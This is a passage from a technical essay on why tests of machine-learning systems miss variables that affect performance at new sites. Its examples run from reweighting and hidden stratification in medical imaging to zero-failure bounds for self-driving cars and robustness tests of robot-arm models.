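O'Brien and colleagues' reweighting method, introduced in the first section, predicts a system's accuracy at a new site from tests done elsewhere. Let A(c) be the accuracy measured under recorded condition c, and let P_new(c) be how often c occurs at the new site. The prediction is

Σ_c P_new(c) · A(c).

Suppose a detector is 98 percent accurate by day and 80 percent accurate at night, and half the images at the new site will come from the night. The predicted accuracy is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

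Suppose that water on the lens scatters headlight beams, so that a wet lens matters at night but not by day, and that nobody recorded whether the lens was wet.

| Lens at night | Accuracy | Share of night images at the test site | Share at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 88% | 80% | 30% |
| Wet | 48% | 20% | 70% |
| Average accuracy at night | | 80% | 60% |

The true accuracy at the new site is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79 percent. If the threshold is 85 percent, the engineers will have wrongly placed the site inside the operating envelope. A million more night images from the test site wouldn't have helped, because they would only have made the 80 percent estimate more precise.

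For an unrecorded variable u, the true accuracy minus the prediction is

Σ_c P_new(c) Σ_u [P_new(u | c) − P_test(u | c)] · A(c, u).

In the example, the error is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) × (0.48 − 0.88) = −0.10. The factors are the share of night images, the change in how often the lens is wet, and the effect of a wet lens on accuracy. If any of them is zero, so is the error. The prediction is therefore valid as long as no unrecorded relevant variable becomes more or less common within the recorded conditions. A new site where lenses are wet on 20 percent of night images would score 89 percent as predicted, and its engineers would have no reason to suspect the lens. The true score could be anywhere from 73 to 93 percent, depending on how often the lens is wet.

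The simulated robot that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their method shows how failures can seem random when a relevant variable goes unrecorded. The robot had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle, and it collided in 5.47 percent of 100,000 test runs. O'Brien later reported in a 2022 dissertation that the collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. Because the goals were spread evenly over the range, about 23 percent of them were that far away. The collision rate for those goals was about 24 percent. An engineer who had recorded the obstacle's speed and starting time but not the goal's distance would have seen a collision rate of about 5 percent with no clear cause. At a site where every goal was that far away, the engineer's prediction would have been too low by a factor of about four.

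### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Medical data vary in many ways that doctors know about but nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model can score well on average while scoring poorly on one of them.

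Their most worrying case concerns pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist who looked through the errors of a widely copied network noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the test set and found drains in 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90 percent of the time if there was a drain and 60 percent if not.

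Like the ink beside the moles, the drain is a sign that a doctor has already acted. The network did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed it because the condition can kill but is usually harmless once treated. The overall score would have badly misled a hospital that wanted to use the network to find new cases.

Besides spurious features, the subtlety or type of an abnormality can affect performance. A network for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1 percent of 643 fractures, but only 90.0 percent of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. On X-rays of limbs, another network's AUC for detecting abnormalities was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60 percent of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so poor labels may account for part of the difference.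 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that the difference matters much to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

Clustering images by the network's internal features recovered some of this structure without labels. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 84 percent of images in the low-error cluster and 17 percent in the high-error cluster. Clustering barely separated the limb images by hardware, which appeared in 26 percent of one cluster and 29 percent of the other.

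Developers often divide their test sets by whatever the hospital recorded, such as age and sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to those attributes. A drain is easy to see and label, and in this case the label was missing only because nobody had asked for it.

### Recorded but unsuspected

Hospitals record the direction of the beam in a chest X-ray. In the AP view it passes from front to back, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand, and in the PA view it passes from back to front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examines 112,104 X-rays from the NIH collection. The odds that an image was labeled "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were more than three times as high for AP views, even after adjustment for age and sex. This association doesn't measure any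 network's accuracy, but a network could use the view as a shortcut to predict the label, much as it could use the hospital in Zech and colleagues' study.

Language models provide a clearer case, because the full text of a prompt is always available. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and punctuation. With the model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on the same task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between formats that a person would regard as equivalent. Before that experiment, few people running a benchmark would have thought of punctuation as an operating condition. LLaMA-2-13B is now old and small, and the 76-point difference is a worst case, so we can't infer from it how much formatting matters to current models.

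When many variables are recorded, a program can rank them. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the recorded conditions in a set of driving images by how much each one revealed about a pedestrian detector's errors. The three most informative were brightness, a flag for pedestrians in safety-critical positions, and the type of scene. Such a ranking may well reveal a variable nobody suspected, but it cannot include a condition missing from the records, such as water on the lens.

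Engineers can know and record a variable without knowing its effect. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental program. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25 percent, while its stated confidence was 90 percent.

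The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change caused the failure. It may have been the new angle, as people often say. With two settings for each variable, separating their effects takes up to eight combinations, and Simpson described two. He also didn't give the sample size or the exact accuracy in the original conditions. A targeting engineer would include all three variables in any list of those that matter. As Simpson said, the developers lacked the right training data. According to the article, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians from many angles.

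### Signals that people cannot see

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

The researchers then tried to find out how. Predictions from body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, and predictions from age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made almost no difference. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, yet no single ninth was necessary. When the researchers filtered out everything but the finest detail, the networks still did well on pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise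 as X-rays. The researchers never isolated a feature that was responsible.

Other kinds of image may behave differently. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other known differences between the patient groups.

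None of this establishes that race affects how well a diagnostic network works. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, and a network trained to detect disease might not use the same signal. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate any new difference in diagnostic performance, though they argue from earlier studies that models appear to use the ability to detect race. An experimenter also cannot change a patient's race while holding everything else in the X-ray fixed. The variable that might affect performance is the unidentified signal in the image, and nobody can vary it without knowing what it is.

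Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was about 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues got by training for race directly. Earlier work that Sutariya and Petersen cite found about as much racial information in the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training adds little of it. They also cite evidence that the view of the X-ray contributes a good deal to the recognition of race. However, Everyday AI, reposting an article from MIT News, reports a 2024 finding that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This correlation across models doesn't establish whether the racial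 signal causes the gaps.

With this much uncertainty, guarding against the signal can do more harm than good. Sutariya and Petersen masked everything except the lungs and a margin around them. On X-rays from another hospital, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, as intended. But the diagnostic AUC also fell, from 0.742 to 0.696, and the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs worked better. The diagnostic AUC stayed almost the same, at 0.738, and the difference between groups shrank to 0.068, though it grew slightly on X-rays from the original hospital.

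### The engineers' list and the network's own

In their short 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that gaps like these are built into current safety practice.

1. Engineers describe the operating domain in terms of the conditions that people notice and expect to cause trouble, such as weather, road layout and signs.
2. A network works on arrays of numbers, and the features it relies on differ from the ones people use.
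3. Some conditions will therefore affect the network without appearing on the engineers' list.
4. The same list determines which data the engineers collect, what they test and what they monitor. Passing the tests will therefore not reveal the gap, and may create false confidence.

They conclude that engineers should spend less effort refining the list and more working out the domain in which the network actually performs. They admit they do not know how feasible this is.

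The first premise is hard to dispute. The American braking standard specifies light, rain, fog, smoke and a low sun, all of which make driving harder for humans. The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests fit the rest of the argument, since they help people recognise a pedestrian but caused two of the three cars to fail. Ryan and McDermid's own examples are weaker. One is a photograph of street art that a network labelled as a bus. The other is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where an automated car kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. A human engineer could have listed a person pushing a bicycle, so the crash supports writing a better list at least as well as it supports their argument.

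Experiments on adversarial examples support the second premise. These are images altered so slightly that people see no important difference, but a network changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the right answer well in ordinary data, but that a tiny alteration can destroy and people cannot make sense of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as looking like noise, whereas robust features include visible edges and meaningful combinations of colours.

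In one test, researchers imperceptibly altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A person would see a training set full of wrong labels, but networks trained only on these images classified ordinary new images well, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises a second test, in which removing the non-robust features from the training data made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. Ordinary networks evidently gain some of their accuracy from patterns that people do not use.

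There is less agreement about how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* also reports an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were right well above chance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones, such as small patterns that occur with a recognisable shape, while others are artifacts of the dataset. If a fine pattern always accompanies a visible shape, a list based on visible shapes may cover more of the network's behaviour than Ryan and McDermid expect.

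Adversarial alterations are also deliberate. For the third step of the argument, something in ordinary use has to disturb the patterns. The best evidence here for such a variable comes from Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in shading (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Halimi and colleagues measured how strong each band of frequencies was in an X-ray, and grouped images whose profiles had a similar shape. They did not use the diagnoses or the network's errors to form the groups. These are the AUCs of a network trained on Stanford's X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs, when they tested it on the NIH collection:

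| Group of X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Under 20 / 20 to 60 / over 60 years old | 0.863 / 0.832 / 0.839 |
| Female / male | 0.856 / 0.824 |
| AP view / PA view | 0.827 / 0.845 |
| Worst group by frequency content | 0.645 |

The view made a difference of only 0.018, even though it is closely tied to the labels in this collection. A team that checked the three recorded variables would have concluded that the network worked about equally well for everyone.

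The figure of 0.645 needs some care because it equals the score of the "outlier" group, into which Halimi and colleagues merged every cluster of fewer than ten images. It therefore describes a mixture of unusual images rather than one identifiable condition. The researchers also chose the worst group after seeing the scores. Across three diagnoses and three outside collections, the outliers did worse than average in seven cases and better in two. A separate control provides stronger evidence. Groups formed by frequency content differed in AUC more than random groups with the same sizes and balance of diagnoses, sometimes by nearly twice as much. Something associated with frequency content seems to affect performance, whether it is the scanner, the image processing or the patient. Examining the images and the patients' records did not readily explain the effect.

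Comparing the mistakes of people and networks on the same cases tests more directly whether different things are difficult for them. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares a commercial AI system with an emergency physician on the same chest X-rays, using CT scans to determine the correct answer. Their errors were complementary, meaning that each could catch some of what the other missed. Because the study included only one physician, it cannot show that the AI differs from doctors more than doctors differ from one another. The physician also worked without the patient's history or earlier images, and every patient had been ill enough for someone to order a CT scan.

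Even if networks use different features from people, the list may still cover every important condition. A network might recognise pedestrians by a texture that people ignore, but if only rain and darkness disturb that texture, a list that includes rain and darkness is enough. Ryan and McDermid must also assume that some unlisted condition disturbs the network's features and varies in use. The strips and the X-rays suggest that this happens but don't show how often. The fourth step is also too strong for a team that tests on a large random sample of real use, because common unlisted conditions would then show up as unexplained failures. It holds when engineers construct tests from the list, as they do for most track and simulator tests.

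### Known unknowns

Engineers may be sure that some variables are missing even when they cannot name them. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies its title phrase to failures of military autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data from its development, but such data are rarely available on a battlefield. Smoke, damage and enemy deception degrade the data, and conditions in a war vary more than any sample that developers can collect beforehand.

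A "known unknown" is usually a question we know we can't yet answer, such as how a detector performs with a wet lens. Holland Michel uses the term in a weaker sense, in which we know only that the failures exist. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates why this matters to soldiers. If tests had shown that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers could watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of hot radiators for people in a way that testing had never revealed, they would have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting was over.

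In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) released with the report, Holland Michel called autonomous systems "unique" in having failure modes that are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable. That seems overstated, since ordinary machines also fail in ways nobody foresaw. The difference is probably one of degree. An engineer investigating a cracked wing can use the theory of metal fatigue, but a network's engineers may not know which features it uses.

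The same uncertainty makes it hard to assign responsibility, which *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) describes as a paradox. It may not be possible to hold a commander responsible for a technical failure that no one could have specifically anticipated. But everybody knows that autonomous systems fail, and that may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Responsibility therefore depends largely on whether a failure was unforeseeable or merely unforeseen. The problem with the radiators seems foreseeable, since a journalist could think of it without any access to the system.

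## Why test data alone cannot reveal every relevant variable

Collecting more test data sometimes reveals a variable that engineers had not thought of. For example, a radiologist looked through a network's errors and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. But some variables would stay hidden in any amount of ordinary test data, and others would show up only with more data than anyone can collect.

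### Two explanations for the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which data cannot show which of two features a network should rely on. Each data point has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a correct answer, Y, all of which are either 0 or 1. Half the data points come from one environment, such as a clinic, and half from another, but nobody has recorded which came from where.

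In one process that could have produced the data, X₁ causes Y, and the two agree 75 percent of the time in both environments. X₂ follows Y, matching it 80 percent of the time in the first environment and 90 percent in the second. If doctors drew the ink beside the moles after judging them, and some clinics drew it more consistently than others, the ink behaved like X₂. In the other process, X₂ causes Y and agrees with it 85 percent of the time in both environments, while X₁ follows Y, matching it 80 percent of the time in the first environment and 70 percent in the second.

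Multiplying the rates gives the share of examples of each kind. If X₁ is the cause, for example, both features match Y in 60% of the examples from the first environment (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6).

| | X₁ causes Y, first environment | X₁ causes Y, second | X₂ causes Y, first environment | X₂ causes Y, second | Pooled, for either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match Y | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
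| Only X₁ matches | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ matches | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The pooled shares are the same whether X₁ or X₂ causes Y, so a million more examples would only make the estimates of those shares more precise. The most accurate rule for the pooled data is to predict that Y matches X₂, which is right 85 percent of the time. Suppose that in a third environment the feature caused by Y matches it only 10 percent of the time. The rule's accuracy would drop to 10 percent if X₁ causes Y but stay at 85 percent if X₂ does. The engineers cannot tell from their data whether the change of environment would affect the rule's accuracy.

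Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the answer, so that its relation to the answer stays the same everywhere. They show that for any pooled distribution of inputs and answers that involves a spurious feature, a different process would produce the same distribution while making at least part of that feature invariant. A method that receives only pooled inputs and answers therefore cannot identify the spurious features without a further assumption. This is a deeper problem than underspecification, where many networks fit the data equally well, because even perfect knowledge of the pooled distribution would not be enough to determine which features to trust.

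They confirmed this with two sets of coloured handwritten digits, one for each process. In the first set the shape of the digit was the invariant feature and its colour was spurious, and in the second set the roles were reversed. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the answer only 10 percent of the time. These are the test accuracies in percent:

| Method | Given environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
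|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment Inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

IRM searches for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. EIIL works similarly but first estimates the environments from a first network's mistakes, while LfF gives extra weight to examples that a first network gets wrong. Both EIIL and LfF assume the first network relies on the spurious feature. EIIL did well when the spurious feature was colour, the easier feature to learn from the pooled data, but failed when colour was the feature it should have kept. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both datasets.

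### What time and place can add

With environment labels, the engineers could have found the answer in the table by looking for the feature whose rate of agreement with Y stayed the same in both environments. Such labels are often missing, but the time or place of each example may be recorded, and Lin and colleagues work out when such an auxiliary variable, Z, is good enough to use instead. Their method, ZIN, searches for the way of grouping the examples by Z that makes the relation between features and answers differ most between groups, and penalises the network for using features whose relation to the answers differs.

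Write H(Y | X) for the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve from X, and ρ(Z) for a division of the examples into groups by Z. Under some technical assumptions, the method finds the invariant features Xᵥ if two conditions hold:

1. H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every division, so that once the invariant features are known, Z gives no further help in predicting the answer.
2. H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for each spurious feature Xₛ, some division and some C above zero, so that knowing the group helps a classifier that uses the spurious feature.

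In the example where X₁ causes Y, the environment label meets both conditions. It does not improve predictions of Y from X₁, but it lowers the best loss achievable with X₂ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Lin and colleagues prove that their method fails if either condition does not hold. They also show that groups made from the inputs and answers can violate the first condition, so engineers cannot in general replace a missing Z by dividing up the pooled data.

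How much Z helps depends on what it records. In a smile-recognition task where smiling correlated with gender in the training data, ordinary training had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6 percent. ZIN did no better with one annotation of each face other than gender, but reached 63.5 percent with four, including whether the person looked young or wore glasses, and 67.3 percent with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0 percent. In another task, networks learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. Accuracy rose from 58.3 percent with ordinary training to 66.1 percent with location as Z, but only to 62.5 percent with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate also helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

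The second condition is harder to meet for a variable nobody suspects. If every clinic in the data marks the same share of its melanomas with ink, dividing the data by clinic or date will not change how well ink predicts melanoma, and ZIN will keep the ink as a reliable feature. The first condition is hard to check because checking it requires knowing the invariant features. Lin and colleagues therefore advise engineers to choose Z using prior knowledge of how it is connected to the answer.

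Researchers can also build prior knowledge directly into the system. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. Its AUC was 0.998 on new images from those hospitals but 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. Converting every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. A simpler correction that standardised each colour channel did just as well. Both corrections slightly lowered the AUC on new images from the original hospitals, to about 0.996, so a team that chose by that score would have picked the uncorrected network. The researchers corrected the colours because they already knew that hospitals stain tissue differently.

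### A few labelled points outside the training range

Aguilar and colleagues also show that a small amount of the right data can help a great deal. Their main example compares sin x with a polynomial approximation to it. The root-mean-square difference between the two is about 0.0016 between −π and π, but about 230 between π and 3π. An engineer with data from only the first range might easily pick the wrong function.

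Let ε be the average difference within the training range, n the number of observations there and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee picking the right candidate, whichever it is, with a probability above

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. With 200 observations and a σ of 0.1, this is about 55 percent, little better than tossing a coin. Unlike the limit proved by Lin and colleagues, this one weakens as data accumulate. With about 26,000 observations it rises to 90 percent.

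Testing candidate models where their predictions disagree takes much less effort. In one experiment, the true curve was sin x, and the training data were 200 noisy points between −π and 0. The candidates were a model built from sines and cosines, two polynomials and a straight line. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out parts of the training data, picked the candidate that extrapolated best 81.3 percent of the time. The researchers then chose between the candidates using a few labelled points from a strip just beyond 0. The table gives the percentage of correct choices over 300 repetitions.

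| Width of the strip, as a share of the training range | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64.7 | 78.0 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| 10% | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| 20% | 99.0 | 98.7 |

Ten points from the wider strips worked better than a hundred from the narrowest. For two known candidates, doubling the difference between them on the strip helps as much as quadrupling the number of points.

The experiment had only one input, so it was obvious where the training range ended, and one of the candidates was correct. An engineer who knows that the training images contain no fog can similarly label a few foggy images. But nobody can deliberately collect points just outside the training range of a variable they have not identified.

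### Too many combinations

Even a complete list would leave more combinations than anyone could test. Suppose engineers list eleven conditions, such as street lighting, rain, clothing and camera height, and choose six settings for each. That gives

6¹¹ = 362,797,056

combinations. At one track test a minute, day and night, trying each of them once would take about 690 years. A simulator that ran a thousand tests a second would finish in just over four days, but with eighteen conditions it would need more than 3,000 years.

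Engineers need far fewer tests if most failures depend on only a few conditions. Eleven conditions with six settings each form 55 pairs, and each pair has 36 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,980. Each test includes one combination from every pair, so a well-chosen set of tests (a covering array) can include all 1,980 without being very large. This approach is called combinatorial interaction testing, and *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes it as assuming that most failures involve few conditions.

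*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. This measure is practical because engineers can list the pairs that occur in use but not in training without estimating any probability distribution. However, they must divide continuous conditions such as light into a few settings, and their choice of settings can hide differences in performance. For example, a tester who stopped at 10 lux would have missed how much better the Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's tests braked for black clothing at 20 lux.

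There is much less evidence that failures of learned systems depend on only a few conditions. According to *TestifAI*, earlier uses of the approach in deep learning concentrated on making tests diverse and covering combinations of conditions, and did not model how the conditions jointly affect behaviour. Testing most pairs of conditions would not show that testing pairs is enough. Kidd and Spivey's results fit the assumption, since the failures they found depended on clothing alone or on clothing and lighting together. But their tests varied too few conditions to reveal a failure that requires four or five.

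Aguilar and colleagues constructed a case in which testing one variable at a time is misleading. A network had to predict a quantity that depended partly on the product of the sines of four angles. In the test inputs, each angle was shifted by a full turn, which changed the raw numbers but not the correct answers. Giving the network an angle's sine and cosine instead removes the difference between the original and shifted inputs. The typical test error was 0.353 with no angles converted, 0.503 with one, 0.599 with two, 0.535 with three and 0.009 with all four. An engineer who converted one angle at a time would have concluded that the conversion made things worse. Because the researchers chose a quantity in which all four angles interact, the experiment shows that such cases are possible but does not show that they are common in practice.

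Testing every combination of the listed conditions would still miss any variable that is not on the list. If a twelfth condition with six settings also mattered but stayed at one setting throughout, all 362,797,056 tests would cover only a sixth of the full set of combinations.

### What a record without failures shows

Engineers can run the system in ordinary use and count its failures instead of building tests from a list of variables. The count includes failures caused by unlisted variables as well as listed ones, but this method requires a lot of data when failures are rare.

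Suppose a system has a failure rate p and completes n independent trials without failing. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could therefore still fail about once in a thousand trials.

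Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, examined whether test driving alone could show that self-driving cars are safe. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet did have fatal crashes, estimating its death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

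A fleet can be larger than that. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one participant pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same cars would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven a distance of that order, so the mileage itself is now feasible for a large operator.

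The more lasting difficulty is that the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the cars drove. If P(c) is the share of miles driven under condition c, and p(c) is the failure rate there, the record limits only the average,

Σ_c P(c) · p(c).

Suppose 0.1 percent of the 275 million miles, or 275,000 miles, were in heavy snow. For snow, the rule then gives a limit of 3/275,000, or about one death per 92,000 miles, which is a thousand times the limit for the whole record. If the company then moves to a city where 10 percent of driving is in heavy snow, the death rate there could be a hundred times the human rate without contradicting the original record. If the record included no snow, there would be no limit for snow. The same reasoning applies to an unlisted condition, except that nobody can work out how many of the miles included it.

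Miles also provide less evidence than the formula assumes if they are not independent. Ten cars in one snowstorm meet much the same conditions, and miles driven with last year's software may not apply to this year's. Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* noted that the calculation describes the best case, in which everything stays the same and all the evidence is relevant, but still found it useful for exposing claims based on far too little driving. Kalra and Paddock contrast autonomous vehicles with parts such as air bags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because the operating conditions are well defined and easy to recreate.

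The same participant argued that no company starts from zero, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence its engineers already had. In an invented example, the engineers are 90 percent sure that the car causes one death per billion miles and see a 10 percent chance that it causes one per 10 million. The probability of driving 30 million miles without a death is 97 percent at the lower rate and 5 percent at the higher one. Such a record would raise their confidence in the lower rate to 99.4 percent, with about a ninth of the 275 million miles. But the initial 90 percent has to be based on something such as design analysis or track tests, and those depend on the engineers' list of conditions.

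### Carrying a result to a new setting

A company that moves its cars to another city needs to know which of its old results still apply. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. If z is age, x the treatment and y the outcome, the obvious estimate for New York is

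P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The asterisks refer to New York, and do(x) means the experimenters assign the treatment instead of letting patients choose it. This is the same reweighting O'Brien and colleagues used for a perception system, and it is correct if people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills but not age. Language skills are related to age but have no effect on the treatment, and they differ between New York and Los Angeles. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the result in New York may well be different. The recorded data cannot show which explanation is correct.

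The same thing could happen with a pedestrian detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is 90 percent accurate with a dry lens and 50 percent accurate with a wet one. Nobody recorded whether the lens was wet, but the car logged whether the windscreen wipers were on. The wipers have no effect on the camera. At the test site, the wipers were on for 90 percent of the images with a wet lens and 10 percent of those with a dry one.

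| | Lens wet | Wipers on | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test site | 20% | 26% | 82% |
| New site, same weather but more sensitive wipers | 20% | 50% | 82% |
| New site, more rain | 50% | 50% | 70% |

In the test data, accuracy is about 62 percent with the wipers on and 89 percent with them off. Reweighting these figures for the new site predicts 76 percent, which is wrong under either explanation. With an accuracy threshold of 80 percent, the new site is inside the operating envelope if the wipers are more sensitive and outside it if there is more rain.

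Pearl and Bareinboim represent the necessary knowledge in a "selection diagram". It has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. If researchers leave out an extra arrow, they are assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Given the diagram, a set of algebraic rules determines whether a result can be carried over and how to adjust it. The diagram itself has to come from scientific knowledge of what differs. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption attracts criticism.

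An engineer who suspects that some unlisted variable differs at the new site can allow for it by adding an arrow to the diagram that points to the detector's accuracy. The diagram then does not justify applying the old accuracy figures to the new site, so the engineer has to collect labelled images there.

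## Finding the relevant variables by experiment

Following the definition of a performance-relevant variable, researchers can test for one by changing one condition, holding the others fixed, and measuring the difference in performance. Kidd and Spivey did this on a test track by changing a mannequin's clothes. In a simulator, researchers can run such experiments thousands of times from exactly the same starting point. Some of the most thorough experiments of this kind use simulated robot arms.

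These robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs the arm's next movements. Researchers often compare VLA models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten. The best models succeed in well over 90 percent of attempts.

### Seven conditions in LIBERO-Plus

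In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLA models, varying seven conditions one at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the models in percent. The second row is a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the usual wrist camera, so it has only the fixed camera overlooking the scene.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's starting position | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
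|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Several models that succeeded about 95 percent of the time fell below 30 percent when the camera or the arm started in a different position. Each change lowered the average success rate of all ten models by about 60 percentage points. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, although some moved the camera to twice its original distance.

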